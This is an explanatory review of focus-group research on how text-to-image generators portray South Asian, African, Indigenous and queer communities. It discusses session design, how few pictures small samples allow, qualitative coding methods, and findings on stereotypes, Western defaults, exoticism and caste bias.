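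When researchers generate pictures during a session, participants can see that nobody has picked out the worst ones. They can also test their own explanations by requesting new pictures, which a prepared set doesn't allow. In the focus groups run by Ghosh and colleagues, a prompt for "Indian people in Suits" produced pictures almost entirely of men, so participants asked for "Indian women in Suits" and got women in saris.

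Live generation takes time, which is partly why Ghosh and colleagues showed just four pictures per prompt. It also prevents anyone from checking a picture before the group sees it. Qadri and colleagues prepared their images in advance for reasons of time and safety. The safety concern is serious, given that many students in Punjab used the counsellor provided by Rastogi and colleagues' project, although these students were deliberately looking for harmful pictures.

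The drawback of preparing images is that researchers control what participants see. A fixed selection rule limits this control. Qadri and colleagues kept the first two pictures from each generator, so they could not choose the most offensive or the most flattering. But they had tested the prompts beforehand, so they chose the prompts with some knowledge of what the generators would produce.

A sensible compromise is to prepare a main set by a fixed rule and then take requests from the group. A researcher should check each new picture on a separate screen before sharing it, and should save exactly what participants saw. Kiden and colleagues noticed that pictures downloaded from Gemini sometimes had different faces or clothes from the on-screen versions. Their evaluators judged the downloaded versions, but participants in a live session would react to the on-screen ones.

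### What a set of four pictures can show

Four pictures are enough to start a discussion but too few to estimate how often a generator produces something. Suppose that 30% of the pictures a generator makes from a prompt contain a stereotype, and that each picture is independent of the others. The chance that none of four pictures contains it is 0.7 to the fourth power, or 24%, so roughly one group in four would not see the stereotype at all.

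If all four pictures contain the stereotype, the true rate is also uncertain and could be well below 100%. The lowest plausible rate is the one that gives a 5% chance of four out of four. That rate is the fourth root of 0.05, or about 47%, and is called the one-sided 95% lower bound. The result is therefore compatible with a generator that leaves the stereotype out of half its pictures.

| Pictures | Chance of missing a stereotype in 30% of output | Chance of missing one in 5% of output | Lower bound on the rate if every picture shows it |
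|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 86% | 37% |
| 4 | 24% | 81% | 47% |
| 10 | 3% | 60% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 36% | 86% |

The evidence about each generator is weaker when the four pictures are split evenly between two generators, as in the 2023 South Asia study. If both pictures from one generator contain the stereotype, the lower bound for that generator is only 22%. Two pictures each are also far too few to show that one generator is better than another.

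These bounds assume that the researcher decided what to look for before seeing the pictures. A feature that appears in 30% of pictures will appear in all four pictures of a set about 0.8% of the time. If each of the 120 prompts had one such feature, about one set would show it in all four pictures by chance. A researcher who picked out that set afterwards and applied the bound would wrongly conclude that the feature appears in at least 47% of pictures for that prompt.

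The calculation also fails if the pictures are not independent. Kiden and colleagues found that Gemini's pictures from similar prompts were often suspiciously alike when generated close together, even in different windows or for different users. They suspected that the product was reusing earlier work to save computation, but could not confirm this because Google does not publish how the system works. If four pictures are near copies, they count as little more than one, and a single picture gives a lower bound of only 5%. Spacing out the requests may help, and with an open generator researchers can set different starting noise for each picture.

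A researcher with a small set of pictures can claim that a generator produced a certain picture and that participants objected to it for the reasons they gave. If the same fault appears across several differently worded prompts, as the saris did, the researcher can add that it doesn't depend on one particular wording. Showing how common a fault is, or that a generator is free of it, requires many more pictures. Qadri and colleagues showed only four per prompt so that participants could think about each one.

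### Recording the model and the date

A finding about an image generator applies to one version at one time. Ghosh and colleagues ran their groups between October and December 2023 with Stable Diffusion 2.1, so their results do not show what a current product would generate for "Middle-class Indian family". Kiden and colleagues warn that new versions may make their findings out of date.

Researchers sometimes cannot repeat a test because the generator is no longer available. Urman and colleagues collected their DALL-E 3 data in January 2025. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* page, the company retired DALL-E 3 from its cloud service on 4 March 2026, and existing installations there no longer work. The newest OpenAI model that Urman and colleagues tested was GPT-Image-1.5, in April 2026, but OpenAI now tells developers to choose between two versions of gpt-image-2.5. Researchers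 can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of an open generator, but it may not be the one that most people use.

A company can change the image generator, the rewriter or the filters behind a product such as "Gemini" without changing the product's name. Researchers should therefore record the exact version if the company discloses it, the date, the original and rewritten prompts, the language and settings, and the rule for choosing pictures. For the family portraits, the claim would then be that Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced four pictures from one English prompt in late 2023, and that the women in all four appeared to wear saris. Anyone can run the same prompt on a newer generator and check whether the women still appear to wear saris.

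## Running the sessions and analysing what people said

Once the images are ready, researchers have to decide how to show them, what to ask, and how to condense hours of discussion into a few findings. Participants influence one another during a session, and researchers interpret what they said, so readers need to know how both the sessions and the analysis were done.

### Three session formats

For the 2023 study of South Asia, Qadri and colleagues held two 90-minute online sessions for each group, three weeks apart. In the first, participants described good and bad depictions of their culture in films and other media, and discussed how they might judge generated ones. They also saw sample pictures of Western and South Asian subjects. Afterwards, they suggested prompts in a survey. In the second session, they wrote comments on the new pictures individually and then discussed them as a group.

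The gap gave the researchers time to prepare pictures, and the survey let participants suggest improvements for the next session. The samples gave everyone a basis for comparison. Participants saw that the generators could imitate Monet and Picasso recognisably, which made the generators' failures with famous South Asian painters more frustrating. But the samples may have encouraged people to look for unequal treatment.

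For the 2025 paper, Qadri and colleagues asked for private judgments first. Each participant wrote prompts that combined part of their identity with a local landmark or event, such as Punjabi women outside a mosque in Lahore. Participants received the pictures individually and commented on each one before attending a four-hour workshop. At the workshop, they discussed what they wanted from a depiction, reworked prompts back and forth with an AI model, and talked about the results. This format gives researchers a record of what each person thought before hearing anyone else, and it gives the group time to debate in depth, but some people can't spare half a day.

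Ghosh and colleagues ran everything in one session, with five participants, two researchers and pictures generated on the spot. Nobody could drop out halfway, and participants could test a suspicion immediately, but they first saw the pictures in front of the others. The researchers also invited the group to discuss each set instead of asking each person in turn, so a participant's silence could have meant agreement, disagreement or shyness.

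Smaller groups also give each person more time to speak. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people in total, or about three per group. In a 90-minute session, three people could each speak for up to 30 minutes, while eight would have about 11 minutes each.

### What researchers ask

In the 2023 study, Qadri and colleagues asked participants what each picture "got right" and what the generator did poorly. Asking only about failures can easily turn a session about misrepresentation into a list of complaints. The favourable answers also showed that the failures were uneven, since participants thought the generators drew North Indian landmarks such as the Red Fort more accurately than landmarks in Pakistan and Bangladesh.

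Ghosh and colleagues first asked an open question about what people thought of the pictures, then asked what satisfied or dissatisfied them. Finally, they asked whether participants would show the pictures to non-Indians as good representations of Indian culture, and why. Johnson and colleagues asked a similar question about single objects. They asked blind participants to imagine that a media company needed help choosing pictures of a guide cane, and to say whether each picture could be shown or should never be shown. Participants in Kerala and Tamil Nadu could also answer "needs improvement".

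Asking participants about outsiders makes them think about a picture's consequences, but it also changes the standard they apply. A Pakistani participant in the 2025 workshops pointed out that ambassadors would want the most flattering pictures of the country. Similarly, someone might find a picture accurate and still not want foreigners to see it. Researchers can avoid confusing the two judgments by asking separately whether a picture is accurate and whether participants would want outsiders to see it.

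Qadri and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that they deliberately left both "good" and "representation" undefined in these questions so that participants could supply their own definitions. One participant came from Kashmir, where Muslims are the majority. A picture that includes Muslim women in hijabs may count as diverse elsewhere in India, but for Kashmir she also wanted to see Muslims without hijabs and non-Muslim women. If the researchers had defined "good" as including India's religious minorities, they would have scored a picture of women in hijabs as a success and might never have heard her objection.

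The drawback is that answers are hard to compare. When two people call a picture bad, one may mean that it is inaccurate and the other that it is insulting. A facilitator can ask them to explain during the session, but nobody can ask what a brief written comment meant after the session has ended.

### Keeping the discussion open and safe

People in a group may go along with a confident speaker out of politeness or because they doubt their own knowledge. In the 2023 study, Qadri and colleagues divided any group of more than six into two breakout rooms for the main activities. Participants could speak, type in the chat, write on slides or post anonymously on a digital whiteboard. One researcher led the discussion while one to three others silently took notes.

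Anonymous posts make it easier to raise a sensitive point, such as the complaint that "India should not stand in for all of South Asia". But a reader cannot tell the writer's region, caste or religion, or whether several posts came from one person. Private notes with a name attached avoid this problem, though people may be less frank in them. As another precaution, Johnson and colleagues asked participants in their Indian groups for individual answers before opening the discussion.

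These precautions don't stop people changing their minds, nor should they. A Sri Lankan participant in the 2025 workshops said that each member of a group notices different things, and that everyone would have "a more keen eye" next time. Researchers who record opinions before and after the discussion can see who changed their mind, but they have to ask why, because the record looks the same whether someone learned a new fact or gave in to pressure.

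The pictures can also upset people. One woman in the Indian focus groups called the endless saris "so demeaning". Explaining the harm can be a burden too. In the 2023 study, participants from an oppressed caste described the stereotypes about Dalits in depth, while others did not. A facilitator who relies on one Dalit participant to explain every picture that shows them puts pressure on that person, possibly in front of people from higher castes.

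Qadri and colleagues told participants that they would not tolerate harassment and checked the pictures before the session. Researchers should also warn participants what kinds of pictures to expect, and let them skip one or leave without losing their pay.

### When participants cannot see the pictures

Johnson and colleagues read alt text, a written description of an image for people who cannot see it, aloud to their blind and low-vision participants. A blind member of the team drew up a template so that every description covered the same features. For a cane, these included its shape, material and colour. Each participant brought a partner, usually a sighted friend or relative, and the two discussed the pictures. The researchers let participants choose their own partners because sighted strangers may misunderstand what a blind person needs. Each pair had its own workshop, with short breaks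 to prevent fatigue.

Alt text conveys only what its writer chose to include. These descriptions left out the surroundings, so participants discussed only the object, whereas the Indian groups often commented on the whole scene. This mattered little for the canes, since the generated pictures showed them alone. For a picture of a person using a cane, the same template would leave out a pitying bystander or a gloomy room. The template may also have influenced which features participants thought important. Their requirements for a guide cane concern its shape, colour, handle and tip, all of which appeared in the descriptions. Those may well be the features that matter most, but the workshops could not have revealed a visual feature that nobody mentioned.

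Participants could instead ask questions about the pictures. In an early stage of *GenAssist* (2023), a project on making image generators accessible, eight blind participants wrote prompts, received four pictures for each and could ask about them before choosing one or changing the prompt. The aim was to help them make pictures, but the method would also suit judging how a group is portrayed. People can't ask about a detail they have no reason to expect, so a researcher could first read a short description of the whole scene, then take questions, and finally ask the sighted partner what else stands out.

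### Reflexive thematic analysis

After the sessions, researchers transcribe the recordings and, where necessary, translate them. Both studies by Qadri and colleagues then used reflexive thematic analysis, a method developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. Thematic analysis means labelling passages of a transcript and grouping the labels into patterns of shared meaning. The reflexive version also requires researchers to examine how their own background and assumptions shape the result. Joy, Braun and Clarke (2023), in *Doing Reflexive Thematic Analysis*, describe six phases:

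1. **Familiarisation:** Researchers read the transcripts repeatedly and note anything that might bear on their question.
2. **Coding:** They attach a short label, called a code, to each relevant passage. One passage can have several codes.
3. **Generating initial themes:** They group codes that seem to share an idea.
4. **Developing and reviewing themes:** They return to the transcripts to see whether each theme fits, and rebuild or drop those that do not.
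5. **Refining, defining and naming themes:** They state the central idea of each theme and where it stops.
6. **Writing up:** They choose extracts and explain what these mean and why they matter.

Researchers often move back and forth between the phases. Eileen Joy, who studied child protection in New Zealand, had already formed her first themes when she changed her theoretical approach and coded everything again.

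Codes can be semantic or latent. A semantic code stays close to what someone openly said, while a latent code describes an idea that the researcher thinks lies beneath the words. Joy used the semantic code "Māori as hard to reach" for passages that described Māori that way, and the latent code "brown-washing" for what she interpreted as token use of Māori words and concepts.

A theme states an idea that many different comments might share, such as "women stand for tradition while men can be modern". "Comments about clothing" is only a topic, because it just collects what people said on one subject. Joy and colleagues also object to the common phrase "themes emerged", which suggests that the themes were already in the transcript. In their view, researchers make themes out of the material and are responsible for the choices involved.

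### Constructivist grounded theory

Ghosh and colleagues used grounded theory, a method the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in the 1960s for building a theory from data. In the constructivist version, associated with Kathy Charmaz, researchers accept that they construct the theory rather than simply discover it. They code transcripts line by line, compare new passages with earlier ones, write memos about their developing ideas, and combine codes into broader categories. They then choose further participants or material to fill gaps in those categories, a step called theoretical sampling. The result should be a theory of how the categories relate.

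In the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke distinguish full grounded theory from "grounded theory-lite", which uses the same coding techniques to develop categories but not a full theory. They consider the lite version similar to thematic analysis. The full version differs more, because thematic analysis is a technique that researchers can combine with many theories, while grounded theory comes with its own assumptions about knowledge and is usually used to study social processes. Thematic analysis would suit a study of what pictures of Lahore mean to people who live there, and grounded theory would suit a study of how users reword their prompts, lose patience and eventually give up on a generator.

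The Indian study looks closer to the lite version. Ghosh and colleagues coded the transcripts individually, line by line, wrote definitions for their codes and combined them through discussion. But they recruited by open advertisement. With theoretical sampling, they might have noticed that participants kept mentioning the missing north-east and recruited more people from there. Their main results are definitions of two harms, exoticism and cultural misappropriation, and they sorted other remarks under five harms from an existing list. Their paper puts all this under the heading "Thematic Analysis", so readers can't rely on a method's name to know what researchers did.

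### From one remark to a claim

One comment from the 2023 study shows where interpretation enters the analysis. Two generators produced pictures for the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar". A Pakistani participant, P30 in the paper, had hoped for the city's markets, frescos and old woodwork, but said, "What I received was a dusty street with a few rickshaws." Qadri and colleagues published their themes but not their codes, so the codes here are illustrative.

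An analyst could give the remark the semantic code "street instead of heritage" or the latent code "city reduced to poverty". P30 doesn't mention poverty in the published passage, so an analyst who chooses the latent code is inferring it from the dust, the rickshaws and the pictures themselves. The choice affects the findings, because with the semantic code the remark resembles another participant's complaint that there was "nothing recognizably Varanasi" about pictures of that Indian city. Qadri and colleagues treat the Varanasi complaint as a failure to recognise a subject, which they separate from stereotyping.

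The researchers placed P30's remark under stereotyping, in a theme about South Asia as impoverished and under-developed. Other comments in this theme describe "congested spaces and poverty" in pictures of Mumbai, and Pakistani markets without any upscale shops. Grouping these remarks was a second act of interpretation, because P30 wanted to see the city's past, while the participant who commented on the markets wanted to see the country's present. The two remarks share a theme only if "under-developed" means lacking anything to be proud of, old or new.

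The last step is the claim that such pictures show South Asia as an outsider sees it. Part of this claim came from participants, one of whom compared the pictures to "tourist's photos", while P30 spoke of a "Western vision of the East". Qadri and colleagues then linked these comments to scholarship on Orientalism. This is the largest step, because a picture of a dusty street doesn't reveal whose view it represents, and a resident of Peshawar could have taken a similar photograph. The claim is reasonable if it means that the pictures resemble a familiar way of portraying the region. Showing that the generator learned this view from foreigners' photographs would require tracing the training data.

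Some Pakistanis would also judge the street differently. At the Pakistani workshop for the 2025 paper, one participant asked whether the group really wanted AI to "wash away our sins" by removing electricity poles. Another wanted the poles and stray cats left in. They were discussing other pictures, so they did not contradict P30, but they evidently didn't think a shabby street is offensive in itself. The more defensible version of the theme is that people object when a generator shows nothing but shabby streets, though four pictures can only suggest that pattern.

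### How to judge an analysis

Readers can first check whether researchers report cases that limit their own themes. In the 2023 study, Pakistani participants complained that women in generated pictures constantly wore veils and headscarves, but Qadri and colleagues also report that participants did not find these inherently wrong in pictures of a religious subject such as Eid. This detail makes the finding more credible and precise. If every quotation in an analysis supports the theme, the researchers may have left such cases out.

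Researchers should also describe their own standpoint. Ghosh and colleagues state that three of the five authors grew up in India, one is a second-generation Indian, and one is an American of Bulgarian-Turkish origin. All five live in the United States. Readers can use this to judge where to be careful, since researchers who live abroad may be especially alert to how foreigners see India. But a list of nationalities does not show how anyone's background affected a particular code. Joy's account is more useful. She was studying the use of "early prevention science" in child protection, and she writes that she was once an enthusiast for it but is now a critic, and that she kept a journal to question her interpretations.

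Publishing a study's materials lets readers check the analysis. Ghosh and colleagues published quotations, coding frameworks and the generated pictures, so a sceptical reader can look at the pictures and decide whether the codes fit. But readers can't tell from selected quotations what the researchers left out, and publishing full transcripts could reveal who the participants are.

Researchers can also take their themes back to participants. Qadri and colleagues left joint analysis to future work, so the paper does not show whether P30 would have accepted the theme of under-development. Johnson and colleagues compared their finished criteria with participants' verdicts on the workshop pictures. They acknowledge that this was a weak test because they had used the same verdicts to write the criteria. Participants can say whether a researcher has understood what they said, but they are less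 able to judge a pattern across groups they did not attend. If participants reject a latent theme, the researchers should report the disagreement and explain why they kept the theme.

### Whether analysts need to agree

Many researchers instead check their coding by writing a codebook, a fixed list of codes with definitions, and having two or more people apply it separately. They then measure how much the coders agree, usually with a statistic called Cohen's kappa.

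Braun and Clarke reject this test for reflexive analysis. They argue in the University of Auckland guide that there is no single accurate way to code a passage, so high agreement may show only that the coders had the same training. Two people who have learned to code every mention of dust as poverty will agree about P30, but both may have misunderstood what P30 meant. Braun and Clarke add that codebooks tend to produce superficial codes because these are the easiest to apply consistently.

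One objection to reflexive analysis is that readers need some protection against an analyst who finds whatever they expected to find. If one competent researcher codes P30's remark as poverty and another codes it as missing heritage, the study's conclusion depends partly on who did the coding, which is a problem even when the analysis is described as reflexive.

How much agreement between researchers matters depends on the claim. If a researcher reports that 18 of 25 participants complained about poverty, others should be able to apply the same rule and get nearly the same number. They need not arrive at the same interpretation of what those complaints mean, but the researcher must show why the one offered is better than the alternatives.

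Braun and Clarke accept that working with a second coder can reveal assumptions and missed details. For the 2025 paper, Qadri and colleagues discussed their disagreements until they resolved them, which probably improved the themes but also hid the disagreements from readers. Publishing a few of the disputed passages with the competing codes would have shown which findings depended on a close judgement.

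## What communities report about depictions of their cultures

Qadri and colleagues identified three failures from their 2023 discussions about Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. The generators sometimes did not recognise a subject at all, sometimes depicted a more dominant culture instead, and sometimes depicted the right subject as a cliché. The pictures came from generators of that time, including DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and Parti, so they do not show what a current product would draw. However, later studies found some of the same faults in newer products and in pictures of very different countries.

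### Subjects the generators did not recognise

"Heer Ranjha" is a famous love story from rural Punjab. When the researchers used the title as a prompt, the pictures showed only a man, without Heer, the woman in the story. A Pakistani participant described him as a stereotypical monarch from northern India, although Ranjha comes from a farming family. Someone who did not know the story could easily have thought the pictures were good.

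The generators also failed to reproduce the styles of Rabindranath Tagore, the Pakistani painters Sadequain and Gulgee, and the Bangladeshi painter Zainul Abedin, although they could imitate Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt and showed Sherlock Holmes with his usual attributes. One Indian participant asked whether a machine that recognises Picasso's style can equally recognise Warli painting, an Indian folk art.

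Many failures were partial. The Mughal Empire had a distinctive architecture, but prompts about its cities and buildings produced buildings that participants thought looked Ottoman, Gulf Arab or even East Asian. The generators had apparently associated the prompts only with something vaguely "Eastern". Within India, they depicted majority subjects better than regional ones. They did not depict Rajwadi Holi, a regional version of the spring festival, at all.

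Not every participant wanted the generators to improve. When the generators failed to produce a print in the style of kalamkari, a traditional Indian textile art, an Indian participant argued that easy mass-produced copies can push the original makers further into obscurity. A developer who collected thousands of kalamkari designs for training might fix the failure but cause the makers new harm. A Pakistani participant wondered whether it was better to opt out, because so much existing media is skewed that the output will never be representative.

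### Dominant cultures as defaults

Prompts that named no culture produced Western pictures. "A photo of a house of worship" gave American-looking churches, and "Toddler in marketplace" gave several white toddlers in what looked like Western grocery stores. White people also appeared for "People eating street food in Lahore" and "People celebrating Holi". A developer could defend the first two results as based on an assumption about who writes prompts in English, but that defense doesn't cover the last two, because those prompts indicated a culture.

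Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants also found that the images represented South Asia as India. They thought the clothes in pictures of a "South Asian family" looked Indian. Some tried "Deshi", a spelling that refers to Bangladeshis, whereas Indians and Pakistanis use "Desi". They thought the people in the resulting pictures looked like they came from Rajasthan, in north-western India.

Even prompts that named Bangladesh sometimes produced Indian imagery. "Bangladeshi Language Day" produced Hindi text, although the day commemorates people who died in 1952 demanding recognition for Bengali. For Bangladesh's war of independence, the generators drew men in turbans, and one participant said they looked more like Indian soldiers. The Indian groups raised this problem less forcefully, since the saris that looked wrong to Bangladeshis were familiar to them.

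The images favoured some Indians over others. A Dalit academic noticed that images for "Indian cultural dancers" showed upper-caste forms such as Bharatanatyam but none of the folk dances of more marginalized castes. The images also included bhangra, which men dance, but not giddha, a women's tradition. Another participant objected that the images for "Indian houses of worship" were mostly of Hindu ones.

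Participants in the Indian focus groups that Ghosh and colleagues held later in 2023 had similar complaints. Pictures of "festivals of India" had the garlands and forehead marks of Hindu festivals. Wedding pictures included the sangeet, a musical celebration most common at North Indian Hindu weddings, but no Muslim nikah or church altar. Participants also noted the absence of Pongal, a southern festival, and Durga Puja, an eastern one. Since almost 80% of Indians are Hindu, a random set of festival pictures would be mostly Hindu. But population does not explain the northern bias, because only about 28% of Indians live in northern India.

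However, the dance pictures in the Indian focus groups do not fit a northern default, because they mixed features of Odissi, from eastern India, and Bharatanatyam, from the south. Both are prestigious classical forms, so caste and status explain these pictures better than region does. A researcher who recorded only the region of each dance would count the pictures as evidence of variety and not notice that folk dance was missing.

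### Poverty, exotic scenery, caste and religion

The third failure identified in the 2023 study is the use of tropes, or recurring clichés. Participants from all three countries recognised the trope that the region is poor, as in the dusty Peshawar street, and one Pakistani participant felt the images looked like pictures from 50 years ago. An Indian participant objected that the generators made the villages of Adivasis, India's Indigenous peoples, look dirty, and said that real Adivasi homes are clean and beautiful even where people are poor.

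In the later Indian groups, the images showed rich and middle-class families smiling in colourful clothes and gold jewellery, and poor families frowning in dull clothes. One participant thought the poor families also had darker skin, and another asked why only the rich were celebrating.

One example of the exotic trope came from a prompt for a painting of "Queer South Asia". A Pakistani participant called the colours "gaudy", and an Indian participant said that images of Western subjects had more varied colours and styles. The Pakistani participant also thought that the dark, indistinct bodies resembled those in early colonial photographs, which used lighting and chemistry designed for white skin.

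The prompt "Daily life of a Dalit person" produced images of dirt and hardship, with no songs, dances or signs of resistance. A prompt for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali at home produced an upper-caste Diwali. Dalits thus appeared either miserable or indistinguishable from everyone else. The published comments on this trope all come from the Dalit academic who criticised the dance pictures. Her knowledge makes her a good judge of what was missing, but one person's comments cannot show how many other Dalits share her view.

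Pakistani participants also said the pictures showed a narrow version of Muslim life. In pictures of a "Political protest in Pakistan", every man wore a shalwar kameez, the national dress, and most wore prayer caps, although Pakistani men commonly wear Western clothes. Pictures of an "Islamic city" focused on mosques, as if the residents, one participant said, "don't have a life" outside religion. Many Pakistani men do wear prayer caps, so none of these pictures is false by itself, but together they mislead because they leave out people who dress or live differently.

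### Exoticism and cultural misappropriation

Ghosh and colleagues named two further harms, exoticism and cultural misappropriation. They use "exoticism" to mean that broad depictions exaggerate certain features of a culture, often at the expense of accuracy. Their main example is the saris, which kept appearing when participants asked for Western clothes and then for suits.

Other details in the prompt had just as little effect. South Bombay is one of India's richest districts, but "Indian woman from South Bombay" produced women much like those for "Indian woman", whom one participant had called "village women". A prompt for Indian people in America produced grassland and buildings that looked Indian. Markets in the images were lit in pink and neon blue, and one participant said that even real markets decorated for the evening were less colourful.

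Participants blamed the training data, which they thought consisted mostly of images of women in saris or of India as white visitors see it. One said that Google Search gives a more representative view of the country. If so, suitable photographs exist online, but they may still be rare in a generator's training data, because a search engine selects which images to show.

Cultural misappropriation usually means that outsiders, such as a colonial power, take something from another culture. Ghosh and colleagues use the term for any detail that a picture wrongly places "outside of its appropriate context", as in the breakfast pictures. Participants knew they would see four pictures and expected each plate to show food from a single region. A vegetarian from Gujarat was also offended by what looked like fried eggs in each picture.

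In the pictures of dancers, the posture and dress suggested Odissi, in which the headpiece sits near the back of the head, but the generator had placed the jewellery above the forehead. One participant could not identify the ornaments and said the picture had "lost that specificity".

Participants said that women who looked South Indian wore northern-style saris, and that women who looked North Indian wore southern ones. This evidence is weaker because it depends on guessing an invented person's origin from her face, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that readers may disagree with such guesses. The headpiece is a better example because the rest of the costume identifies the dance.

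### New harms or finer names for old ones

Exoticism overlaps heavily with stereotyping, and Qadri and colleagues had already reported it as a trope. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* that it is more than visual stereotyping because it persists whatever details the prompt adds.

One study asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of people from 16 countries doing everyday things such as cooking, hiking and getting groceries, with 25 pictures per prompt. It then used CLIP, a model that converts a picture into a list of numbers, to compare each picture with ones made from a prompt that named only the country. A similarity near 1 means adding the activity hardly changed the picture. The average was 0.40 for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and 0.74 for the other 13 countries,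 which included India, Egypt and Mexico. Papua New Guinea had the highest score, 0.88. The pictures showed its people shirtless and in face paint whether they were cooking, working or sitting on a plane.

The score covers the whole picture, so it cannot by itself show that clothing in particular stayed the same. The researchers also looked at the pictures, which showed Americans and Britons in aprons, polo shirts and office clothes but still showed Mexicans in sombreros. Together, the scores and the pictures are good evidence of persistence in Stable Diffusion.

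However, persistence is a weak reason to call exoticism a separate harm. The 2024 definition does not mention persistence, and ordinary stereotypes can persist too. For example, a generator might keep drawing men when the prompt asks for female engineers, which is a stereotype but not exoticism. Researchers would do better to report the exaggerated feature and its persistence separately. Persistence matters to users because they can correct a default by adding a few words, but cannot easily correct a feature that appears however they word the prompt.

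A better argument for the term "exotic" comes from the definition of stereotyping that Ghosh and colleagues took from earlier research. That definition covers beliefs about the personal attributes of individuals. A neon market has no personal attributes, so "exotic" describes the problem more accurately than "stereotyped".

Cultural misappropriation also overlaps with an older category, erasure, as with the breakfast plates. But the picture of the dancer with the wrong headpiece adds a wrong element as well as leaving out the right one. A person who knows Odissi can find that error in one picture, whereas finding an erasure often requires many. Deciding what counts as the "appropriate context" is harder, because hotels serve dishes from several regions at one breakfast and women wear saris from other states.

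Both terms are best understood as more specific names for known harms. They help developers diagnose faults, because showing too many saris probably needs a different correction from misplacing a headpiece.

### The same faults in other countries

Kiden and colleagues tested Google's Gemini in 2025 with evaluators from eight countries. Evaluators in five of the groups, from Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Qazaqstan and Uganda, repeatedly said that the clothes came from their culture but were too patterned, excessive or out of date. In the Pakistani pictures, the shalwar kameez resembled a theatre costume. This closely matches the complaint about saris, although the generator, year and most of the countries differed.

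Generators also mixed neighbouring cultures outside South Asia. Qazaq evaluators found Uzbek, Kyrgyz, Mongolian, Chinese, Russian and Georgian elements in pictures of their country. South Koreans saw Chinese and Japanese elements, which they found demeaning or insensitive because people so often misunderstand East Asian cultures. Gemini dressed a Swiss man in Bavarian lederhosen. The only German-speaking Swiss evaluator noticed the mistake, but the French-speaking ones did not. This mixing therefore affects wealthy European countries too, and a national group can miss an error if nobody in it knows the relevant region.

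In workshops before the evaluation, the prompt "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American-style bacon and eggs. Most participants disliked this, but some accepted that a generator needs some default for vague prompts, as long as it is not always Western. Several suggested that a generator should offer breakfasts from different places and let the user choose. A Rohingya participant from Myanmar had tried almost every AI platform he could find, but even with detailed descriptions, the faces and objects looked nothing like those of his people.

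The Ugandan evaluators saw only rural scenes and poor people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One remarked that a house in 2025 does not have to be a grass-thatched hut. Workshop participants connected such pictures with charity appeals. They asked for pictures of children engaging with technology, then of African children, and finally of a Congolese village. A British participant thought the African children looked "regimented", like children in pictures from the United Nations and aid organisations, while those in the first picture seemed to be enjoying something like a museum visit. A South African participant replied that the village picture reflected daily life in rural Africa. Because the last prompt specified a village, the difference between the first two pictures is stronger evidence of bias.

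Nigerian students also wrote prompts about aid for Rastogi and colleagues, such as "Children receiving UNICEF charity" and "Sudanese Children in a hospital". Because these prompts already describe children in need, the resulting pictures cannot show that a generator adds need unprompted, but they could still show whether it depicts the children with dignity.

Other faults depend on one country's history or its most successful exports. Everyday scenes contained colourful decorations that Mexicans associate with the Day of the Dead, an autumn holiday, and Mexican evaluators blamed the 2017 Pixar film *Coco*. South Koreans thought many pictures resembled Korean television dramas more than Korean life. In the student submissions, Rastogi and colleagues found pictures that broke religious norms, ignored local customs or contained ominous symbols. None of these problems fitted existing lists of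 harms. Prompts about religion also formed a distinct cluster in India.

A researcher can reasonably look for Western defaults, festive clothes in ordinary scenes, rural poverty and confusion between neighbouring cultures in pictures of almost any non-Western country. The researcher has to learn from the people depicted which film, festival or animal causes offence. The evidence also has large gaps. For example, Kiden and colleagues' workshops included people from Lebanon and Tunisia, but none of these studies held a discussion specifically on pictures of Arab communities.

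### Indigenous, queer and trans people

In their 2025 study, Ghosh and colleagues also added the word "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans and Australians. The resulting images showed Indigenous people in traditional dress and headgear whatever they were doing. When the prompt mentioned caps, other Americans wore baseball caps while Indigenous Americans still wore feathers. For a prompt about Parliament, the images showed other Americans in official chambers and Indigenous Americans around a fire.

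These pictures show that the clichés persist, but the interpretation comes from four researchers who grew up in India, not from Indigenous people. An outsider can see that a cap has turned into a headdress, but someone from a particular nation might also notice that the headdress belongs to another nation or that only certain people may wear it.

The Indian focus groups also noticed that queer people were missing from the pictures that contained the saris. Every picture for "Middle-class Indian family" and "Indian couple" appeared to show a man and a woman as the couple, though neither prompt specified gender. Four pictures per prompt are too few to establish that the generator never draws a same-sex couple.

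*Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) studied how image generators depict people who are not cisgender, meaning that their gender differs from the one assigned to them at birth. The researchers compared pictures that three generators produced for terms such as "trans", "nonbinary" and "two-spirit", an Indigenous North American identity, measuring how realistic the pictures looked and how often they contained nudity, symbols or flags. They found stereotyped and sexualised depictions. They also surveyed non-cisgender people about possible harms and remedies, recruiting on social media and through the organisation Queer in AI. Respondents had to know something about AI, which helped them anticipate technical problems but excluded people who might only come across the pictures.

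Filters against sexual content can also cause harm by blocking depictions of some groups. In the Indian groups, Stable Diffusion's filter blocked "Indian Goddess" as unsafe but let through pictures of an "Indian God" with a bare torso. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists, cites earlier evidence that moderation systems can lead to biases against LGBTQ+ people. Blocking the word "trans" to prevent sexualised pictures of trans people would replace a demeaning depiction with erasure. The same paper notes that researchers have done comparatively little empirical work on queer people's experiences with generative AI.

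### Caste and the newer generators

In 2025, Ghosh and colleagues studied caste again, using prompts that differed only in the group they named. The images of an Indian college professor showed a Brahmin, a member of the highest-ranked caste, sitting in what looked like a classroom, and a Dalit teaching outdoors with students on the ground. In the temple images, the Brahmin was inside and the Dalit was outside.

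India outlawed caste discrimination in 1955, but some temples still restrict Dalits, so the second pair resembles a real injustice. This picture might be the right illustration for an article about that injustice, but when the prompt only mentions a Dalit person at a temple, it presents exclusion as normal.

Religion and region produced similar contrasts. A Hindu surgeon wore a surgical cap, which hospitals require for hygiene, while a Muslim surgeon wore a religious skullcap. People from the north-east tended to wear red. The researchers speculated that red might be common in the region's traditional dress, but did not think they knew the region well enough to be sure. They selected the published pairs as examples, so the pairs show that the generators can produce these contrasts but not how often they do.

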